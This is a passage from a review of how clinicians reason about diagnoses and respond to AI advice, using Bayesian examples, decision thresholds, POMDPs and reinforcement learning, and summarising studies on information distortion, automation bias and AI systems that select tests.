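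This is an argument, not an experiment, so it cannot show how often clinicians reason this way. A stable rule can also be inaccurate, since it can give the same wrong answer every time.

The accounts differ on what a clinician looks for next and when they stop.

| Account | Finding sought next | When the search stops |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetico-deductive | One that helps confirm or exclude a hypothesis | One hypothesis has enough support and its rivals do not |
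| Illness scripts | One that the matching script leads the clinician to expect | The patient fits the script well enough |
| HyGene | One that bears on the few hypotheses in working memory | Retrieval stops after repeated failures, and there is little left to test once one hypothesis remains |
| Fast-and-frugal tree | The next on a fixed list, whichever diagnosis is ahead | A check gives an answer that ends the sequence |

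The models also give an AI different roles. In a fast-and-frugal tree, the AI's output is one more check, and its effect depends on where it comes in the order. A clinician who stops at an earlier check, such as the swollen leg, never reaches the AI's output. If the output comes first, it may decide the diagnosis regardless of the clinician's own confidence, in which case a deference threshold would not describe how the clinician reasons.

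### How a leading diagnosis changes the reading of evidence

A clinician considering the same three hypotheses might learn that the patient is coughing up phlegm. In this invented example, the finding occurs in 20% of patients with an embolism, 70% of those with pneumonia and 40% of those with heart failure. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching likelihood, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 1.

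| | Starting probability | Likelihood of the finding | Product | New probability | New probability if 0.20 is misread as 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embolism | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Pneumonia | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Heart failure | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

If the clinician interprets the cough correctly, pneumonia is the most likely diagnosis, at 0.54. But a clinician who already favours embolism may reason that many embolism patients cough, and set the likelihood of a cough given embolism at 0.45 instead of 0.20. Embolism then stays first, at 0.44, as it would with any likelihood above 0.42. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and only the estimate of how often embolism patients cough differs.

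Psychologists call this information distortion, which means evaluating new information in a way that supports a belief one is already forming. It can strengthen the leading diagnosis, as here, or weaken a rival. For example, misreading the likelihood for pneumonia as 0.30 would also keep embolism first, at 0.37. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016), in *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, point out that the usual method cannot distinguish these two effects because it measures only the total advantage given to the leading diagnosis.

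Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012) measured that advantage in *Information Distortion in Physicians’ Diagnostic Judgments*. They gave 102 physicians three patient scenarios, each with two competing diagnoses. Each scenario began with information favouring one diagnosis, followed by findings that favoured neither. After each finding, the physicians rated which diagnosis it supported and how likely each diagnosis now was. A control group of 36 physicians rated the same findings in random order, outside any scenario, to provide an unbiased baseline.

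The physicians in the experimental group read the neutral findings as favouring the diagnosis they already preferred, and did so more when their belief in it was stronger. On a 21-point scale, this distortion averaged 1.04 points among those with more than ten years in practice and 1.78 among the less experienced. In the last scenario, the physicians also saw findings that contradicted the opening information. Among those who had initially favoured the diagnosis the opening information suggested, 56% kept it. Physicians who distorted more were more likely to keep it, with an odds ratio of 1.4, though the 95% confidence interval of 1.03 to 1.79 means the link could be very weak.

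Misreading a finding slightly can change the clinician's decision when their confidence is near the deference threshold. In the illustrative embolism case, the clinician starts with 0.80 confidence in an embolism, and the threshold is 0.85 if the two errors are equally bad. Suppose that, before seeing the advice, they notice a finding that is equally common with and without an embolism but read it as 1.5 times as common with one. Their odds rise from 4 to 6 and their confidence to 0.86, so they override advice they should have accepted.

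The 2012 experiment gave physicians every finding, so it could not show how distortion combines with their own search for information. In the 2009 study, Kostopoulou and colleagues let 84 family physicians search for information about a simulated patient, a 60-year-old former smoker whose chest pain had begun while he was lifting a washing machine. He thought he had pulled a muscle. If asked, he reported that the pain came on when he gardened, stopped when he rested and was getting worse, all of which can be signs of heart disease. A heart problem could not be excluded, so the safe course was to investigate.

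Forty-seven physicians (56%) diagnosed only a muscular cause, and 45 of them sent the patient home with painkillers. The other two managed him safely, so the researchers counted them with the cardiac group in later comparisons.

| | Cardiac group (39) | Muscular group (45) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of findings requested | 20 | 16 |
| Average time spent | 9 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| Asked for a resting electrocardiogram | 82% | 37% |
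| Asked whether rest relieved the pain | 74% | 38% |
| Asked to feel the chest for tenderness | 64% | 89% |
| Read important findings correctly (52 physicians interviewed) | 75.9% | 40.1% |

The interviews showed that the two groups interpreted the same answers differently. Physicians in the muscular group knew that heart pain typically comes on with exertion and eases with rest, but many decided that gardening was not real exertion, or that rest helped because the patient had stopped using the injured muscle. The cardiac group mostly took the same answers as signs of angina, which is chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. Neither group was significantly more certain of its diagnosis than the other.

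These interviews took place after the physicians had made their diagnosis, so some of the explanations may be later justifications. Kostopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this and cite other research in which distortion before a decision was more than twice as large as distortion after it. The control group in the 2012 experiment gives firmer evidence that physicians' interpretation of information does shift. In *The Role of Predecisional Information Distortion in Misdiagnosis*, Nurek, Kostopoulou and Vadillo (2016) still considered it an open question whether the shift leads to wrong diagnoses.

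The 2009 results also suggest that hypotheses, rather than a short fixed list, guided the search for information. Participants made sixteen to twenty requests per patient, which is a lot for a short list, and the two groups asked for different things. However, the case was deliberately ambiguous and each request took only a few seconds, so physicians may use shorter checks in routine cases.

### Confirmatory search and premature closure

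Two other errors can leave a clinician with the same wrong diagnosis as distortion. In a confirmatory search, the clinician looks for findings likely to support the leading diagnosis and neglects those that might favour a rival. In the three-hypothesis example, this clinician examines the legs to confirm embolism and never asks about a cough. In premature closure, the clinician settles on a diagnosis before testing it adequately, in this case by stopping at 0.5. A clinician who distorts asks about the cough but misreads the answer. More information would help the first two clinicians but might not help the third.

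These errors often occur together. The muscular group in the chest-pain study asked for less information, focused on the chest wall and misinterpreted more of what they learned, so their wrong diagnoses cannot be attributed to a single cause.

In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) used reading time to test for premature closure. They gave 58 fourth-year medical students 12 written cases, some with a conspicuous but misleading finding at the beginning or end. Students should spend less time per word if the misleading finding made them settle on a diagnosis too early, and more if it made two diagnoses compete in their minds. The researchers concluded in favour of premature closure. But written cases supply all the findings at once, so reading time is only an indirect sign of when a clinician would stop asking questions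 or ordering tests.

### Where AI advice enters

AI advice can add a hypothesis that the clinician did not recall. If an AI lists heart failure for a clinician who had thought only of embolism and pneumonia, the probability of embolism should fall from 0.63 back to 0.5, even though the clinician has learned nothing new about the patient. The two-diagnosis calculations cannot represent this benefit.

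The advice can also move a hypothesis already on the list higher. If pneumonia moves into first place, any later distortion will favour pneumonia instead of embolism. Clinicians can also distort the advice itself. In the illustrative case, a clinician attached to embolism who reads the likelihood ratio of "no embolism" as 0.30 instead of 0.18 ends with a 0.55 probability of embolism instead of 0.41, and keeps that diagnosis.

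A third possibility is that the advice redirects the search, for example by marking a spot on the scan that the clinician then examines more closely. The advice can also end the search: the clinician may feel reassured enough to stop if the AI's diagnosis matches their own, or may adopt a contrary diagnosis without checking it.

The 2017 study of first impressions recommended supporting physicians while they generate hypotheses. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* reports three experiments that tested such support by giving physicians a list of possible diagnoses early on. The lists made no significant difference compared with a control group. There was some evidence that physicians treated a list containing the most likely diagnosis as confirmation of what they already thought. Physicians who were very certain at the start asked for less information, evaluated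 it with more bias and changed their diagnosis less often, with or without suggestions. A clinician's initial confidence may therefore affect the final choice both as the starting probability in Bayes' rule and by changing how much evidence the clinician gathers and how they interpret it.

### Physicians thinking aloud with AI advice

Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions*, observed these effects by asking physicians to think aloud. The participants were 12 experienced radiologists and 68 novices, 38 of whom were still medical students. Each decided whether three patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). They saw the first patient's CT scan without AI advice. For the other two, they also saw a table of lung measurements and AI advice reading "COPD" or "no COPD", which was right for one patient and wrong for the other. The experimenters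 told them that the AI was 90% accurate.

In the main experiment, 47 novices got 77% of diagnoses right without advice, 90% with right advice and 55% with wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, 36 of the 44 novices included in the analysis first reached the right diagnosis, but only 24 gave it as their final answer, so at least 12 gave up a correct diagnosis. When the advice was right, at least four of the eight who started with the wrong diagnosis corrected it.

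Jussupow and colleagues calculate that, with an AI that really was right 90% of the time, the novices would have been right in about 87% of cases, which is better than the novices alone but slightly worse than the AI alone. If the AI's accuracy did not change how the novices reacted to right and to wrong advice, the advice would help them as long as it was right more than about 61% of the time.

From the recordings, questionnaires and interviews, the researchers identified five patterns of reasoning.

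| Pattern | What the physician does | When the final diagnosis is right |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Reads the data and finds that the AI agrees, or bases the first diagnosis on the AI's | Usually, if based on the data; only when the AI is right, if based on the advice |
| Belief conformity | Follows whichever they trust more, themselves or the AI, without rechecking the data | When the trusted side is right |
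| Self-justification | Rechecks only the data behind their own diagnosis | When their first diagnosis was right |
| System-justification | Looks for data that support the AI, or for a reason why it made an error | When the AI is right, if they support it; when their first diagnosis was right, if they explain the advice away |
| Active consideration | Rechecks the data for both diagnoses | Usually |

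Self-justification and system-justification resemble information distortion in which the leading diagnosis is either the physician's or the AI's. One participant saw several signs of COPD, read the advice "no COPD" and settled on emphysema, a kind of lung damage that is often part of COPD. This let him accept that the patient was ill without contradicting the AI. Another attributed the AI's answer to a single lung measurement, although the experimenters had made sure that all the measurements pointed to the right diagnosis.

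Physicians who explained the advice away were about as confident as those who actively considered both diagnoses, with average ratings of 3.34 and 3.30. Those who simply favoured the AI averaged 1.81. High confidence after seeing the advice therefore did not show that a physician had checked it properly.

The researchers arrange the patterns for disagreement into a sequence. A physician first compares their trust in themselves with their trust in the AI, and decides at once if one clearly outweighs the other. Otherwise they go back to the data. The first step resembles the equal-cost rule, which compares the physician's confidence with the AI's accuracy. Novices who were right 77% of the time and believed the AI was right 90% of the time had good reason to defer, and some of their wrong acceptances came from applying a sensible rule to a false accuracy figure. Their mistake was not going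 back to the scan and the measurements, which were still on the screen and would have shown that the advice was wrong.

The experienced radiologists never based their first diagnosis on the advice, and they ignored contrary advice more often than the novices did, even when it was right. Ten of the 12 were right without advice, ten with right advice and eight with wrong advice. These results did not differ significantly from the novices', but a sample of 12 was too small to detect any but a very large difference.

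Participants in the experiment also could not order another test or ask a colleague, which removed one of the clinician's three options. Half of those who favoured the AI said they would have liked an expert's opinion. In a hospital, some of them might have asked for more evidence instead of wrongly accepting the AI's advice.

### Notes, summaries and other AI information

An AI can influence a diagnosis even when it doesn't suggest one. Yi, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI*, interviewed physicians and surveyed 39 about how they reason and use AI. The physicians described following a patient's condition across several visits and revising earlier interpretations, often without writing this reasoning down. They used AI mainly to write and summarise notes, and its notes often left out how the illness had changed or how the physician had interpreted it.

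In HyGene, a summary is part of the cue that brings diseases to mind. If the summary leaves out that a patient's breathlessness has worsened over three visits, the next clinician may not think of a disease that develops slowly. Yi and colleagues did not test this effect. Their small survey relied on physicians' descriptions of their own reasoning, and physicians may be unable to put some of that reasoning into words.

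Sivaraman and colleagues studied how separate pieces of AI information, which they call reasoning cues, influence physicians. They observed six intensive care teams, then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud about treating patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each physician decided on four difficult cases, three with an AI display. The displays combined eight kinds of cue, including features that made the patient unusual, a risk score, the treatments other clinicians had given similar patients, and a recommended plan.

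Some cues helped the physicians resolve contradictions in the patient's data, while others led them to consider alternatives or prefer a particular plan. The physicians valued a cue when it addressed a part of the decision they were unsure about, suited what they were trying to do and gave them new information. A record of acceptances and overrides would miss much of this influence, since a physician can reject a recommended plan and still change their mind because of an unusual feature on the same screen.

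The study concerned treatment rather than diagnosis, and each display produced only five or six decisions per case. The researchers deliberately chose cases on which experts could reasonably disagree, so the study shows how the cues changed physicians' thinking but not whether the cues improved their decisions.

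## Modelling the choice to test, accept or override with reinforcement learning

The deference threshold applies when a clinician must accept or override the AI's advice at once. In practice, clinicians can usually gather more evidence first, and after each result they decide whether to gather more or stop.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models such a sequence when the decision-maker cannot directly observe the underlying state, which here is the patient's disease. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) gives the example of a doctor who is unsure what is wrong with a patient and can wait, order tests or proceed to a more radical treatment such as surgery.

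### The parts of the model

Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, define a POMDP by seven parts. The table applies them to the embolism case.

| Part | In the embolism case |
|---|---|
| States | The patient has an embolism or does not, and the clinician cannot see which |
| Actions | Order a test, consult the AI, diagnose embolism, or diagnose no embolism |
| Observations | A test result or the AI's output |
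| Transition function | The chance that the disease changes while the clinician gathers evidence, set to zero here |
| Observation function | The chance of each result given the disease, such as 85% for a correct AI output |
| Reward function | The cost of each test and the harm of each wrong diagnosis, counted here as losses |
| Discount factor | How much a later loss counts compared with an immediate one |

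Once the AI has returned "no embolism", diagnosing no embolism means accepting its advice and diagnosing embolism means overriding it.

The clinician's belief is the probability they assign to each state. They update it with Bayes' rule after each observation, with an extra step if the disease can change between observations. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every belief, and solving the POMDP means finding the policy with the lowest expected loss.

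In this model, AI advice is an observation like any other. Asmar and Kochenderfer apply this approach to artificial agents that receive suggestions of varying quality and can request one in exchange for a score penalty. In a chase game called Tag, an agent that ignored suggestions scored −10.7 on average. An agent that always followed the least reliable of three suggesters scored −13.7, while one that weighed the same suggestions by their true reliability scored −8.0. Poor advice was therefore still useful to an agent that knew its reliability. Asmar and Kochenderfer assume, as in the embolism case, that the advice and the agent's own observations are independent given the true state.

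The model must also record what the clinician has already done. A typical image classifier returns the same output for the same scan every time, so a clinician who counted each repeat as new evidence could become certain of whatever diagnosis it gave. Asmar and Kochenderfer add a counter to the state to limit how many times the agent can ask for advice, and a limit of one would prevent this error.

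### The Bellman equation

The best action now depends on what the clinician will do later. A test is worthless, for example, to someone who will ignore its result. The Bellman equation handles this by defining the value of each belief in terms of the beliefs that could follow it:

V(b) = minₐ [ C(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

- V(b) is the lowest expected loss the clinician can achieve from belief b onwards, if all their later choices are also the best available.
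- minₐ means that the clinician takes the action a for which the expression in brackets is smallest.
- C(b, a) is the immediate expected loss. For a test or an AI consultation, it is the cost in money, delay and risk. For a diagnosis, it is the harm of each possible error multiplied by its probability.
- P(o | b, a) is the probability of observing o after taking action a with belief b.
- b′ is the updated belief after that observation, and V(b′) is the expected loss from there.
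- Σₒ adds up the terms for all possible observations.
- γ is the discount factor. The embolism case sets it to 1, because a loss an hour from now matters as much as one today.

A diagnosis ends the sequence, so the sum disappears and only C(b, a) remains. Many texts write the equation with rewards and a maximum instead of losses and a minimum, which gives the same policy.

*Integrating Learning from Examples into the Search for Diagnostic Policies* (2011) instead defines the state as the list of test results so far, which the clinician can see. The hidden disease enters the model only through the expected cost of a wrong diagnosis. The two versions are equivalent if the starting probabilities are fixed, because the results then determine the belief. Value iteration solves either version by guessing a value for every state, then recalculating the right-hand side of the equation until the values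 stop changing.

### Solving the embolism case by hand

The smallest useful case needs no computer. Set the loss from a wrong diagnosis at 1, whichever way it is wrong, and suppose that a perfect test costs 0.3. The AI has already returned "no embolism", and q is the probability of embolism after that advice. The clinician can compare three losses:

- Accepting is wrong if there is an embolism, so its expected loss is q.
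- Overriding is wrong if there is none, so its expected loss is 1 − q.
- Testing costs 0.3 and leads to a correct diagnosis, so its total loss is 0.3.

Accepting is best when q is below 0.3, overriding is best when q is above 0.7, and testing is best in between. Multiplying the odds by 0.85/0.15, or 5.67, reverses the Bayesian update and converts these limits to confidence before the advice. A q of 0.3 has odds of 0.43, which become 2.43, or a confidence of 0.71. A q of 0.7 becomes a confidence of 0.93.

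The best policy is therefore to accept below about 0.71, test from 0.71 to 0.93 and override above 0.93. These two thresholds replace the single threshold of 0.85, which applied when the clinician could only accept or override. The clinician at 0.80 should now test instead of accepting. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer call the two thresholds the testing threshold and the test-treatment threshold, and calculate them from the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of treatment.

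A cheaper test widens the middle range.

| Cost of a perfect test | Accept below | Override above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

When the penalty for testing is less than 0.15, the lower limit falls below 0.5. A clinician who thinks embolism is the more likely diagnosis should then never accept contrary advice from this AI without testing.

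An imperfect test narrows the range in which testing is worthwhile. If the test is right 90% of the time for patients with and without an embolism, a clinician who follows it is wrong in 10% of cases, so using it at a penalty of 0.3 is equivalent to using a perfect test at a penalty of 0.4. This calculation also assumes that the test's errors are unrelated to the AI's, which is doubtful if the test is a radiologist reading the same scan.

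Unequal harms shift the range in which testing is best. Suppose a missed embolism is four times as bad as needless treatment, and testing carries a loss of 0.3 times the harm of needless treatment. The clinician should then accept only below 0.31 and override only above 0.93. At 0.80, overriding has an expected loss of 0.59, so testing is better if its loss is lower than that. Under the earlier calculation, this clinician should treat, because that calculation did not include the option to test.

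Working backwards one more step with the same method gives the AI's value before anyone consults it. The table compares four plans for 100 patients whose probability of embolism is 0.80. It again assumes equal harms and leaves out the cost of the AI itself.

| Plan | Wrong diagnoses | Tests | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose embolism in everyone | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Test everyone | 0 | 100 | 30 |
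| Consult the AI and adopt its diagnosis | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Consult the AI and test only if it disagrees | 3 | 29 | 11.7 |

The AI reduces the loss by 5 when no test is available and by 8.3 when one is. The reduction is larger with a test because the AI identifies the 29 patients for whom testing is worthwhile, when testing everyone would not be. Much of the benefit of AI advice can therefore come from choosing whom to investigate further, and an experiment that allows only acceptance or override will miss that benefit.

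### Information gain and expected value

With several tests available, the clinician needs a way to rank them. One common measure is expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about the disease. For two possible diagnoses, the uncertainty at probability q is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

in units called bits. It is 1 bit when q is 0.5 and zero when the diagnosis is certain. The expected gain is H before the test minus the average of H after it.

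Expected value instead measures how much a test reduces expected loss. The two measures can rank tests differently. An example is a choice between two hypothetical tests for the 29 patients for whom the AI returned "no embolism", 12 of whom do have one.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results among the 12 with an embolism | 6 | 10 |
| Positive results among the 17 without | 0 | 6 |
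| Expected information gain | 0.32 bits | 0.17 bits |
| Loss avoided if the errors are equally bad | 6 | 4 |
| Loss avoided if a missed embolism is four times as bad | 0 | 3 |

Test A provides nearly twice as much information as Test B, and it is the better test when the two errors are equally bad. When a missed embolism is four times as bad as unnecessary treatment, Test A has no value. A positive result confirms an embolism that the clinician would have treated anyway, and a negative one leaves a 26% chance of embolism, still above the action threshold of 20%. A negative result on Test B lowers the chance to 15%, so the clinician can withhold treatment.

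Looking only one test ahead can also make a useful test seem worthless. Treating all 29 patients without testing causes 17 units of harm. Test A alone does not reduce this, and Test B alone reduces it to 14. If the clinician orders Test A first and gives Test B only to patients with a negative result, the harm falls to 10, 4 units less than with Test B alone, provided the tests' errors are independent. The Bellman equation captures this benefit because V(b′) includes the option of further tests.

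Information gain still has practical advantages. It does not require quantifying the harm of each error, and it is much easier to calculate than the value of every possible sequence of tests.

### When the case is too large to solve exactly

A realistic case can have too many possible states to calculate them all. With 20 yes-or-no findings, each present, absent or not yet checked, there are about 3.5 billion. Reinforcement learning avoids this calculation by having a program, called an agent, treat many simulated patients. The agent tries different actions and gradually learns which ones lead to the lowest losses.

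Q-learning is a simple version. The program keeps an estimate, Q, of the total loss that follows from each action in each state. After each action it moves the estimate a little towards what happened:

new Q = old Q + α × (loss now + lowest Q in the next state − old Q)

Here α is the learning rate, which controls the size of the correction. Suppose the program's estimate for accepting the advice at 0.80 is 0.40, and α is 0.1. If the next simulated patient has an embolism, accepting incurs a loss of 1 and the estimate rises to 0.46. If the patient has none, it falls to 0.36. Over many patients, with α gradually reduced, the estimates settle near 0.41 for accepting, 0.59 for overriding and 0.30 for testing, which gives the same policy as the hand calculation. The program must keep trying actions that look worse, because an unlucky early run could otherwise make it stop choosing the best one.

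For large problems, a neural network replaces the table of estimates and generalises from the states it has encountered to similar ones. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cost-Effective Medical Diagnosis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2023) apply this approach to blood tests and other measurements. At each step their program either orders a group of tests at a known cost or ends the case with a positive or negative diagnosis, and a wrong diagnosis incurs a penalty.

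How well the learned policy works in practice depends on how realistic the simulated patients are. If the AI's errors are independent of the clinician's in the simulation but overlap with them in practice, reinforcement learning will optimise the policy for conditions that clinicians don't face.

### Adding human limits

A clinician has limited time and memory and only a rough sense of how likely they think each diagnosis is. Computational rationality, an approach in cognitive science, builds such limits into the model and treats behaviour as the best policy available within them. The researcher specifies the person's goals, situation and limits, then uses reinforcement learning to derive the behaviour. With a fast-and-frugal tree, the researcher would have to assume a strategy in advance.

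Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, describe a model of this kind for people searching a computer menu. The simulated user can look at any of eight items, select the one they are looking at or declare the target missing. Each look takes time, a correct ending earns a large reward and a wrong one a large penalty. The program learns a policy over 20 million practice searches, within limits such as how long each look takes and how likely the user is to remember the menu. The task is structured much like diagnosis, with looks in place of tests and a selection in place of the final diagnosis. The approach doesn't require people to learn by Q-learning themselves, since the algorithm is only the researcher's way of finding the policy.

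In the embolism case, each limit changes what the clinician at 0.80 should be expected to do.

Time pressure increases the penalty for testing. If a full waiting room raises it from 0.30 to 0.45, the range in which testing is best shrinks to between 0.82 and 0.87, and the best action at 0.80 is to accept. A clinician who accepts at 0.80 is then following the best policy for the time available, though an observer might call it automation bias.

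Forgetting changes the belief itself. Suppose the 0.80 depends partly on a swollen leg, which is twice as common with an embolism as without. If the clinician has forgotten the swelling by the time the advice arrives, their confidence is 0.67, and they accept the advice instead of testing if the test still carries its original penalty of 0.30.

A clinician who follows a fixed rule can still look erratic if their sense of the odds is noisy. Suppose their estimate is within a factor of 1.65 of the true odds about two-thirds of the time. With limits of 0.71 and 0.93, they would test in about 83% of identical cases, accept in 16% and override in 1%. A clinician who knew about this noise could do better by adjusting the limits, and a full computational-rationality model would find that adjustment.

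A model with this many adjustable limits can explain almost any choice. A clinician might accept at 0.80 because the test is expensive, because they forgot a finding or because they misjudge the AI's accuracy, and researchers cannot tell which from a single decision. They can test the explanation by measuring the limits separately, or by changing one and predicting the new behaviour in advance. For example, they could predict how much more often a clinician will test when results arrive faster, then compare the prediction with what the clinician does.

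### Systems trained to diagnose

Most recent work that combines reinforcement learning with diagnosis aims to build a system that diagnoses well, rather than to model how clinicians decide. Its policies describe what a program should do. The work is useful here for its components and for showing what happens when testing is penalised.

*Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) presents LA-CDM, a system in which a single language model plays two roles. The hypothesis agent states the most likely diagnosis and how confident it is. The decision agent then orders another test or commits to a diagnosis. The decision agent receives a fixed reward for a correct diagnosis, a fixed penalty for a wrong one, and a further penalty proportional to the cost of the tests it orders.

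The hypothesis agent has its own reward for good calibration. If it outputs confidence c, it receives log(c) when it is right and log(1 − c) when it is wrong. When its real chance of being right is p, the average reward is p log(c) + (1 − p) log(1 − c). This is highest when c equals p, so overstating or understating confidence lowers the average reward. A researcher could use the same rule to pay clinicians for reporting their own confidence honestly.

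Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested the system on records of patients with appendicitis or one of three other abdominal diseases, from a set of 2,400.

| System | Accuracy, averaged over the four diseases | Average cost of tests |
|---|---|---|
| LA-CDM before training | 64.5% | $1,522 |
| LA-CDM trained without a penalty for test costs | 82.3% | $1,428 |
| LA-CDM trained with the penalty | 81.3% | $1,296 |
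| Same language model, trained to diagnose from all available results | 92.8% | $3,793 |

The cost penalty reduced spending by about 9% and accuracy by one percentage point. Seeing every available result added more than 11 points of accuracy but cost almost three times as much. Whether LA-CDM stops too early depends on how much harm a wrong diagnosis does, which the researchers fixed when they set the rewards. In the version with no cost penalty, removing the hypothesis agent lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 78.5%, so an explicit hypothesis and confidence helped the program choose.

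The records also restrict what LA-CDM can learn, because they contain only the tests that doctors ordered. If the program requests a test that is not in the records, it has to choose again. Bani-Harouni and colleagues acknowledge that it can learn to skip unnecessary tests but not to discover new strategies.

Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, use information gain instead of reinforcement learning. Their system, ACTMED, uses a language model to generate several plausible results for each possible test and estimate the patient's probability of disease after each result. It recommends the test with the largest expected shift in probability relative to its cost, and the clinician decides whether to run it. In one suspected case of hepatitis C, a liver enzyme test had an expected gain of 0.316. Once its result was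 known, no remaining test had an expected gain above 0.028.

ACTMED stops when no remaining test is likely to move the probability far enough towards 0.5. That rule treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally harmful, so in the embolism case it could stop while a further test was still worth ordering. The experiments also gave every test the same cost. With a limit of three tests per patient, ACTMED diagnosed hepatitis C and diabetes more accurately than the same language models choosing tests unaided. It also did better than the models did with every result available, perhaps because irrelevant results misled them. The data covered only about 1,000 patients, and each task had two possible answers.

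Three experienced clinicians and two senior medical students reviewed 450 of ACTMED's test decisions and judged 94.5% of them reasonable. Several clinicians said its reasoning resembled their own, though they also described ordering some tests because a protocol requires them. These ratings are weak evidence of how clinicians choose tests, since a clinician can find a test reasonable and still have ordered a different one or none.

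The 2026 systems are limited as models of people in the same way, because the learner is a program. The "physician" in *TrustMed-RL* (2026) learns in a clinical POMDP and can decline to diagnose when the evidence remains unclear, but it is a language model first trained on other language models' consultations with a simulated patient. *CLR-voyance* (2026) turns real hospital admissions into a POMDP, also to train a program.

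*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes using clinicians' overrides to improve an AI's recommendations, with the clinician as teacher and the AI as student. A model of clinicians would instead use the same records to explain why they override. It would have to account for sound overrides and for mistaken ones, including those caused by haste or forgetting.

### The cost of checking

Formal work from 2026 examines checking as a choice that costs the user something. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the output. If d is the probability of delegating and s the effort spent on checking, the probability of success is

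(1 − d)p_w + d·p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w

where p_w and p_a are the worker's and the AI's chances of doing the task correctly, and φ(s) is the chance of detecting an AI error. The last term covers errors that the worker catches and corrects. The worker weighs success against the effort of doing, checking and redoing the task.

For any level of checking, the worker's benefit is linear in d, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. A small difference in ability can therefore change behaviour a lot. In Huang and colleagues' illustrative settings, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A fast worker whose skill at checking is just below a critical level does every task by hand, while a fast worker just above that level delegates every task and checks hard enough to catch about half of the AI's errors.

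With the same settings, a slower worker who is poor at checking does best by delegating everything and checking nothing. Success falls from 75% to 65% and the institution loses, but the worker saves enough effort to come out ahead, so the choice involves no bias. The clinical equivalent would be a doctor who bears the inconvenience of ordering a scan while the patient bears most of the harm of a wrong diagnosis. If the test carries a penalty of 0.45 for that doctor but would carry 0.30 on a fair accounting, the doctor will accept the AI's advice at 0.80 when the patient would be better off with the test. Making the scan easier to order might change this choice more than warning the doctor about automation bias.

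In Huang and colleagues' model, the worker chooses before seeing the AI's output and has no diagnosis of their own. The model is therefore a better fit for hospitals where the AI drafts the report than for those where a clinician has already formed an opinion.

Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, gives simulated users a similar choice between solving a problem alone, accepting the AI's answer and verifying it. The users choose better actions more often, but they don't always choose the best one. Under Biswas's choice rule and default setting, with a test cost of 0.3, the clinician at 0.80 in the embolism case would test 73% of the time, accept 23% and override 4%. Noisy beliefs produced similar shares, so we may not be able to tell from choices alone whether a clinician misjudges the probabilities or chooses inconsistently.

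Biswas scores overreliance by outcome, so even users with perfect judgement show some. In simulations, the score rose from about 0.30 to 0.51 when users could see their peers accepting answers without checking them. Biswas presents the simulations as demonstrations of a mechanism and has not fitted the model to clinicians.

*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies when to pay for a human check after an AI's judgement. Its procedure, SCALE, tests a claim about a whole collection, such as whether the share of clinical notes with stigmatising language exceeds an acceptable level. For each item, it can use the AI, use a human, or use the AI and then decide whether to add a human. It keeps a running likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses and stops when the ratio crosses an upper or lower limit, much as a clinician stops testing when the probability of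 disease is high enough or low enough.

In Ham and colleagues' main numerical example, SCALE's cost was up to 36% lower than that of the better alternative between using only humans and using only AI. The savings were largest when the cost of human review was moderate. SCALE does not diagnose individual patients, but one of its principles applies to them: the value of a human check depends on the AI's latest output. In the embolism case, if the clinician at 0.80 accepts the output "embolism", the chance of error is 4%, too low to justify a test with a cost of 0.3. Accepting "no embolism" carries a 41% chance of error, which justifies the test.

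### No fitted model of clinicians yet

Brief searches of preprints and of PubMed, an index of medical research, had found no POMDP or reinforcement-learning model fitted to the choices of clinicians who receive AI advice by October 2026, though one could exist under another description. The two limits of 0.71 and 0.93 are therefore predictions about a well-informed clinician with the stated costs, and nobody has shown that real clinicians have such limits when an AI disagrees with them.

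*Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* examines how endoscopists used AI advice when assessing growths in the bowel. It describes them as revising their confidence in each diagnosis in a Bayesian-like way, treating the AI's output as one more piece of information. This account covers how advice changes a belief, but not the choice between stopping and gathering more evidence.

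van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, did fit a model of gradual evidence-gathering to people's choices. In their first experiment, 46 online participants, recruited from the general public, looked at X-rays of limbs with advice that a bone was or was not fractured, and pressed a key to agree or disagree. The advice supposedly came from an AI or from other participants, and it was right about two thirds of the time. Participants agreed with 82% of right advice and 26% of wrong advice. They accepted AI and human advice about equally often but took 90 milliseconds longer over the AI's.

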